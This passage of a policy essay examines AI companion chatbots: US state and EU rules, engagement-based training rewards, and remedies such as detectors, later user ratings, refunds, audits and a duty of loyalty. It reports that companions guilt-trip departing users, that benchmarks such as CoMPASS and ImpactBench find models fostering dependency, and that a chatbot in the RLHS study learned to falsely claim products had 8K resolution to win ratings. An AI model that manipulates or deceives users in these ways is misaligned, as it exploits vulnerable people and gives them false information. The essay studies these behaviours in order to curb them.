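Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined. She asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a 14-year-old shares a poem and the companion calls it lovely, it is hard to tell whether that is flattery or kindness. The Business Council of New York State warned in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft of the bill would cover homework tutors and coding assistants.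 The final law refers to AI companions instead of "advanced chatbots", but still applies to systems that provide "ongoing, adaptive responses".

California took a different approach in a second law, SB 1119, which its governor signed on September 10, 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the bill. Levy reports that legislation signed in California that month also requires developers to assess the risks to children and undergo an independent audit, which restores a provision that SB 243 had lost.

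A time limit has two advantages over a ban on manipulative replies. Inspectors can check it without judging what a character said, and it weakens the incentive to prolong conversations. If the limit were an hour a day, a company would gain nothing from keeping a child longer than that. But the company would still profit from a child who used the full hour every day, so it could train the chatbot to encourage daily visits or long subscriptions instead.

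### Age checks and parents

Laws for minors apply only if companies can tell who is a minor. SB 243 avoids the need for age checks by covering only users the company knows are under 18, which gives companies a reason not to find out. Oregon's "reason to believe" standard makes it harder for companies to claim ignorance. New York requires companies to check ages by more than one method. At least one must not rely on government identification, and companies must delete the age data afterwards, LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

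Ambrose opposes age checks for all users, bans on chatbots for minors, and legal time limits, arguing that legislators are copying failed social media rules that force companies to collect more personal information, inconvenience adults, and cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose instead proposes a "child flag". A parent would set it once on a child's phone, and every app with age-restricted content would have to check for it.

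The child flag answers the privacy objection well because a companion app would learn only that a user is a child. But parents have to opt in. If 40% of parents set the flag, the app would treat the children of the other 60% as adults, and children with inattentive parents may need the protection most. Phone makers could reduce this problem by asking about age whenever someone sets up a new phone.

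Ambrose also wants parents to decide how their children use chatbots. The CHATBOT Act, a federal bill that Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings, and turn off rewards and push notifications. Ambrose calls the bill flawed but praises its emphasis on parents. A company could comply with these provisions and still train on engagement, since parents can't see why the model gave a particular reply.

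ITIF's report also tells legislators not to "scapegoat sycophancy" or perpetuate an "addiction" narrative. The trials give this some support. Kirk and colleagues found no average harm to emotional health after a month with a warm chatbot, and the agreeable chatbot that Ibrahim and colleagues tested had only a small effect on how satisfying people found human company. But the case for banning chatbots from guilt-tripping a child who wants to log off doesn't depend on whether they are addictive, because a parent could reasonably object to the guilt-tripping even if the child felt fine the next day.

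Differences between state laws also burden companies. Washington requires hourly notices for minors, while Oregon requires them every three hours. A large company can adopt the strictest version everywhere, but a one-person business like Seewa may not know that the laws exist. Many companies will probably ignore the laws unless someone checks, as happened with the loot-box rules.

The constitutional objection is more serious, because a court could strike down an entire law. In September 2025, courts were blocking two earlier California laws on children's online services, one on addictive feeds and one on age-appropriate design, according to the Senate analysis of SB 243. New York's law looks more vulnerable than California's time limits because it restricts what a chatbot may express, including personal opinions. Washington's legislators included a clause that preserves the rest of their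 law if a court strikes down one part.

None of these limits on manipulative engagement protects adults, who are probably most of the paying customers. The woman who ran out of free messages during a quarrel on BIMOBIMO was too old for any of them to cover her. The argument for letting adults choose a possessive companion is good, but it is weaker when they don't know that the company trained it to keep them talking.

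### Europe's ban on harmful manipulation

The EU's AI Act protects adults through two bans in Article 5, which have applied since February 2025. The first prohibits AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The second prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. A separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI was due to apply from August 2026 under the Act's original timetable. It doesn't apply where this is already obvious, so it adds little for someone who has designed their own companion.

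The European consumer organization BEUC and a law clinic at the French university Sciences Po argued in a 2026 report that AI companions violate Article 5. They tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. When a tester asked a Replika companion to be their girlfriend, it replied that it had "thought about asking you the same thing". They found that Replika had strong guardrails but still encouraged dependency, while Character.AI allowed deception and sexualized content without adequate protection.

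The European Commission's guidelines tie the word "purposefully" to the product's intended use, not to what its developer had in mind. A company that built a companion to maximize retention would therefore find it hard to dismiss a clingy reply as an accident.

Proving significant harm is harder. BEUC warns in its report that this condition often excludes psychological harm. A plea that took up twenty minutes of someone's time would almost certainly not qualify, however manipulative it was. The list of vulnerabilities also omits loneliness and grief, although companion apps appeal strongly to lonely or grieving people. The AI Act therefore allows a company to train on engagement as long as nobody can show that the result seriously harms people.

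BEUC and the clinic want the Act to recognize dependency and emotional manipulation as harms in themselves. They also want easier compensation for psychological damage, stronger age checks and more parental oversight. Some of these proposals share the weaknesses of the American laws, but recognizing dependency as a harm would remove the biggest obstacle to using Article 5 against companion apps. Regulators would still need a way to tell dependency from ordinary affection, and researchers have not agreed on a scale for doing so.

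The report's other main proposal is that the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU law that would build on the directive on unfair commercial practices, should ban features "designed to be addictive" and exploitative personalization. A ban on addictive design could apply to the training objective, since a regulator could treat a reward for retention as evidence of what the company designed the companion to do. The company would reply that it designed the companion to be enjoyable and used retention only to measure enjoyment. A ban on exploitative personalization would be harder to avoid. If a companion encouraged dependence only in its loneliest users, as the chatbot in Williams's experiment encouraged drug use only in its most vulnerable ones, the difference in treatment would itself be evidence of exploitation.

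## Ways to change what the system is rewarded for

Most of these laws let a company keep rewarding its chatbot for holding people's attention, as long as it filters out the forbidden replies. Other remedies change the reward itself. A company can train its model towards a different goal, and pricing rules can reduce what the company earns from people who keep using the chatbot against their better judgement.

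### Removing engagement labels

The simplest change is to stop training on whether a user kept talking or came back. Without Chai's continuation label, a reply such as "Sleep well" would no longer score lower because the user then ended the conversation.

Such labels probably favour romance. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed the chats of very heavy users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. The romance may not have caused the extra length, since people who plan to chat for a long time may also be more romantic. A reward model would still score romantic replies highly, because they predict more messages.

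Chai's own results suggest that a company would lose little by giving up the continuation label. Adding it to the retry label raised thirty-day retention only slightly, and that difference could be due to chance. Users would still get fewer bad replies.

A ban on behavioural labels alone would still let companies reward engagement in other ways. At Meta, Nie and colleagues relied on annotators who picked the more engaging reply. A company can also release whichever version people return to most, as OpenAI reportedly did with HH. A rule against engagement labels would therefore have to cover annotators' instructions and release decisions, which only someone with access to internal records could check.

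### Penalizing pressure at goodbyes

A company could instead keep its engagement reward and subtract points from replies that pressure a departing user:

score = engagement − penalty × probability that the reply is manipulative

Suppose the reward for a reply is its engagement score minus a penalty multiplied by a detector's estimate of the probability that the reply is manipulative. "You always leave when I need you" scores 0.8 for engagement, with a 90% probability of manipulation, and "Sleep well" scores 0.2, with a probability of zero. With a penalty of 1, the reward for the guilt-inducing reply falls to −0.1, below the 0.2 for "Sleep well". With a penalty of 0.5, it falls only to 0.35, which is still higher than 0.2. A teasing "one more thing" that the detector misses keeps its full score under either penalty.

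Detectors miss many harmful replies. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) describes SHIELD, a language model that supervises a companion and looks for over-attachment, manipulative engagement and similar problems. It caught 59% of them and passed 95% of harmless cases. If it did equally well on 10,000 chatbot replies to users saying goodbye, 500 of them manipulative, it would catch 295, miss 205 and wrongly flag 475 harmless ones. Training a chatbot against such a detector could also teach it to favour the kinds of manipulation the detector misses.

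De Freitas would keep features that comfort the user, such as constant availability and empathy, and remove those that make the user feel responsible for the companion, such as simulated distress at a goodbye. This distinction is useful for deciding what to penalize, and following it would preserve most of what satisfied users value. The teasing remark fits neither category because it works through curiosity.

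A company might overcorrect and make its characters colder. That may bother people less than companies expect, since *HumT DumT* (2025) found that people generally preferred less human-like language from chatbots. But people who choose a companion app may want the warmth that others dislike.

Outsiders can check this remedy without seeing the reward, by repeating the audit of goodbyes.

### Asking users later

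A more ambitious approach rewards the model for what users think of their conversations afterwards. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Language models played the customers.

In the shopping task, a customer might need a television with 8K resolution. The researchers scored the real benefit as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase lacked the required feature. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television cost $800 would score 0.8.

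When customers rated the chatbot right after the conversation, training raised its ratings, but the real benefit to customers fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When customers saw how their purchase turned out before rating the chatbot, training improved both the ratings and the benefit. In a separate study, real people also did better with the chatbot trained on these later ratings.

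The method works because the chatbot can influence an immediate rating by changing what the customer believes, but a later rating depends on whether the television actually has 8K resolution.

A companion can change the person who rates it. Someone who has stopped seeing friends may call the companion time well spent because there is nobody else to talk to. People who quit in disgust may never answer the survey. A company could partly correct for these problems by asking users to set limits in advance, surveying people who have left, and asking whether users have tried and failed to cut back. Each of these would require the company to collect more private information.

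Later judgements are also scarce. A user who receives 50 replies a day for four weeks produces 1,400 continuation labels but only one monthly rating, and it is hard to tell which replies influenced that rating. At that rate, a million users would need two years to supply 24 million ratings, the number of labelled replies Chai used.

Comparing whole versions of the model would be more practical. A company could randomly assign users to two versions, ask them a month later whether their time with it was well spent, and release the version with the higher share of yes answers. With 3,000 responses for each version, it could detect a difference as small as 60% versus 63%. This needs no new technology, since companies already run such tests to measure retention.

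Anderson and colleagues propose an opt-in mode that optimizes for long-term well-being. Users could ask the assistant to act as a coach who challenges them, and could overrule it. People who are happy with the ordinary product could keep using it, but a company could hide the mode in a settings menu and leave nearly everyone on the version trained for engagement.

### Testing how models behave

Outsiders can check these remedies with behavioural tests. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to provoke manipulative replies. In the user-retention tests, which looked for attempts to build a false friendship, 77% of replies were manipulative. The rate ranged from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B, both now old models.

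*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested four models on 368 prompts based on Reddit users' accounts of their AI companions. All four encouraged companionship more often than they set boundaries, and boundaries became less common as users seemed more vulnerable.

Both tests score single replies to a stranger, so they can miss what happens after a user has confided in a model for months. Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, sent models equally personal messages after different conversations. The replies differed depending on how much the user had confided earlier, and most of these differences were smaller but still detectable after four turns of small talk.

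*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) used longer conversations, in which a language model played four users who grew steadily more attached over up to twelve turns. Judges scored each reply from 0 (keeps boundaries) to 3 (actively encourages attachment). Across all conditions, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average score, 0.14, and an older, fast version of Grok had the highest, 0.99. Models from the same company resembled each other whatever their size, which suggests companies can change this behaviour through training.

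Claude Sonnet 4 played the users and was also the main judge, which could have favoured Anthropic's models. A second judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models almost identically. But under GPT-5.2, the gap between the highest and lowest scores fell from about sevenfold to 2.4-fold, and the results of 10 of the 24 planned comparisons changed. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than the scores. If a law set a maximum score, the same model might pass with one judge and fail with the other.

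The broadest recent results come from *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models in simulated conversations of up to six turns.

| Model | All harmful behaviours avoided | Harmful social behaviours avoided |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66% | 72% |
| Grok 4.6 | 64% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64% | 73% |
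| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 68% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 51% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 50% | 53% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 38% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39% | 35% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30% | 29% |

These totals include problems such as bias and poor legal advice. On the twelve harmful behaviours related to emotional dependence, the models averaged 35%, and the best, Claude Sonnet 5, reached 60%. They avoided inviting the user to continue or come back in 1.7% of conversations. A failure rate that high suggests the test also counts ordinary courtesies, such as "let me know how it goes", as failures. The simulated users were also pushy, so the figures don't describe everyday use.

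ImpactBench also includes an adapted version of HumaneBench, a test by the group Building Humane Technology. One of HumaneBench's eight principles is respect for users' attention, according to Built In. In the adapted version, the ten models avoided harmful behaviours 34% of the time. In the original test, 10 of 15 models began to act harmfully after a simple instruction to ignore human interests, ForkLog reports.

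That result matters for companion apps because their makers write the model's instructions. A model that behaves well in a laboratory may plead with users once a company tells it to play a jealous boyfriend. Kran and colleagues acknowledge that they could not systematically test products' private instructions. Regulators should therefore test the finished app. Because a company could recognize test accounts and treat them better, regulators could also ask volunteers to share conversations from established accounts.

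### Refunds for regretted months

Commercial rules can make a clingy chatbot less profitable without anyone inspecting its training. Epic's refunds went to people who had paid by accident. A companion company could also refund people for months they chose to pay for and later regretted.

In the earlier example of the $9.99 plan, halving churn kept the average subscriber for ten months instead of five and doubled their value from $25 to $50.

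Now suppose subscribers can reclaim the fee for any month they regret, and the app store returns its share too. A refunded month then turns a $5 profit into a $2 loss, the cost of the computing. If better conversations produced the five extra months and nobody regrets them, the subscriber is still worth $50. If guilt produced them, the result depends on how many the subscriber reclaims:

| Share of the five extra months refunded | Value of the subscriber |
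|---|---|
| None | $50 |
| 20% | $43 |
| 71% | $25 |
| All | $15 |

If the subscriber reclaims all five months, the company would have done better to let them go. But it still profits from guilt unless subscribers reclaim more than about 71% of the extra months. Few people will reclaim them if they have to fill in a form, and an attached user may feel that asking for the money back betrays the companion. If the company had to pay back double the fee, the threshold would fall to about 29%.

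App stores could verify the refunds from their payment records. A company might respond by moving sales to non-refundable coins, so the rule would need to cover those too. Some people would also claim refunds for months they had enjoyed. If satisfied subscribers did this one month in ten, the company's monthly margin would fall from $5 to $4.30, and it might raise the price for everyone.

Refund requests would also give the company a record of purchases people regretted, which it could use in training. The training would have to aim at preventing that regret, not at teaching the companion to talk people out of asking for refunds.

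### Spending limits and easier exits

Other commercial remedies are easier to specify:

| Remedy | Who could check it | How a company could evade it | Cost to satisfied users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monthly spending limit that users can't raise until the next month | App stores, from payment records | Sell extras on a separate website | No spontaneous gifts above the limit |
| Prices in real money, with no coins | Anyone who opens the shop | Sell large bundles of messages | Very little |
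| Cancellation outside the chat | Any subscriber | Have the companion plead by email afterwards | None, if they can still choose to say goodbye |
| Notice and a copy of the companion's data before it closes | A regulator, by requesting a copy | Supply a file that no other app can read | Possibly a slightly higher price |

A monthly spending limit caps what the company can earn from a user's emotions. Once someone on BIMOBIMO had reached a $50 limit, another quarrel would earn the company nothing that month. The man who spent $10,000 on a virtual girlfriend would have needed more than sixteen years to spend that much. The limit should apply by default, because the people most likely to overspend may be the least likely to set one.

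If users had a usable copy of their companion's memories and persona, they could switch apps more easily, so a company could not rely on those memories to keep them paying. The copy would not fully preserve the companion, because another company's model might make the same character behave differently. It would also contain intimate details, so users would need to store it safely.

A failing company may have no money left for an orderly closure, so a regulator could require companies to build and test the export while they are still solvent.

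Companies could also write kinder endings for their companions. Knox and colleagues note that neglected Tamagotchis died, which upset children, but some well-kept ones found a partner and left. A companion could similarly leave for a new life when its user wants to stop. Some users would find this comforting, though others might prefer an honest statement that the software is closing.

### Auditing the reward

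An auditor could examine the labels a company trains on, the weight given to each, the instructions to annotators and the measurements the company uses to choose which version to release. The auditor could also train small copies of the model with and without a suspicious reward and compare how they respond when users say goodbye. Users would lose nothing, but the company would have to share trade secrets with the auditor.

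A company could evade a superficial audit by renaming its measures. A "satisfaction score" might consist mostly of session length, so auditors would need the formula and the underlying data. Auditors also should not depend on the company for their next contract. Small developers such as Seewa's often rent or adapt a model trained by another company, and may not know what that company rewarded. Whoever trains the model should therefore bear the main duty, while app makers should answer for their own instructions and tests.

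Linthicum reports that a Stanford workshop co-organized with Anthropic called for closer partnerships between companies and academics, because companies hold the data that researchers need. These partnerships could produce good research, but a company can usually end one if it dislikes the results. Giving researchers a legal right to access the data would be more dependable.

Public disclosure might help some people directly. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), one user described learning about manipulative goodbyes and then avoiding the platforms that used them. Another had noticed that every chat ended with a series of questions. The MIT Media Lab publishes its ImpactBench results as "AI Nutrition Labels", and a similar label could show whether a company rewards longer conversations, though many attached users would probably keep using the product after reading it.

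### A duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty would require a company to put the user's interests first when they conflict with its own, as a trustee must with a beneficiary. The company could still charge for a companion and make it enjoyable, but it could not train the companion to make people feel guilty about leaving, even if it disclosed the practice and the companion said nothing deceptive.

This would cover adults and new tactics that a list of banned phrases would miss. It would also close the gap that disclosure leaves, as long as companies could not ask users to waive it in their terms of service.

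It is hard to decide what loyalty requires when a user's wishes conflict. Suppose a man asks his companion on Sunday to send him to bed at eleven, then asks it on Monday night to keep talking. A loyal companion might remind him once and let him decide. The right response is less obvious if he had told it on Sunday to refuse. Participants in the Stanford workshop disagreed about how much intimacy companions should encourage and where protecting adults becomes paternalism. A court would face the same disagreements, and companies might avoid the legal risk by making companions distant with everyone.

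A narrower version of the duty would be easier to apply. It could forbid companies from rewarding a model for overriding a limit the user has set or a clear statement that they want to leave. The man could still change his mind on his own. Regulators could check compliance against training records and conversations.

### Deleting the model

If a company obtained its training data unlawfully, a regulator can sometimes make it delete the models it built with that data. In 2021, the FTC settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app. The agency alleged that the company had misled users about facial recognition and had kept their photos after they deactivated their accounts. The order required Everalbum to delete the facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos and videos.

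A similar order against a companion company could cover a reward model trained on children's private chats. It would also have to cover any chatbot trained with that reward model, since deleting the reward model does not remove what the chatbot has learned from it. A company could try to evade the order by training a new chatbot on the old chatbot's replies before deleting the old one. Inspectors would need records of how the company made each model, and those are easy to lose when a business changes owners.

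Replacing the model could also distress attached users, as earlier changes to companions did. An order could give the company time to notify users and make the change gradually, but a long delay would let the company keep profiting from the data.

Deletion also doesn't change the company's goal. After complying, the company could collect new conversations with valid consent and train another model to keep users talking. An order aimed at monetized attachment would also need to restrict what the next model is rewarded for.

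### What companies have changed themselves

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, starting with a limit of two hours a day. Outsiders can partly test the ban by opening accounts as teenagers, but they can't tell how many teenagers pass as adults. The change didn't require a different reward for adults. A new owner could also reverse it, as the states warned in the bankruptcy case.

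OpenAI said in August 2025 that it cared less about how long people spent in ChatGPT than about whether they did what they came to do. It also introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions. But it said it still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because it saw this as a sign that ChatGPT was useful.

Anyone can see a break reminder, but only OpenAI can see how much weight it gives return rates when it chooses between versions. Behavioural tests can't settle this, because a company can still select for retention among versions that score well. Published release tests would be more convincing if they showed that a company had chosen a less-used version because its users later said their time had been better spent.
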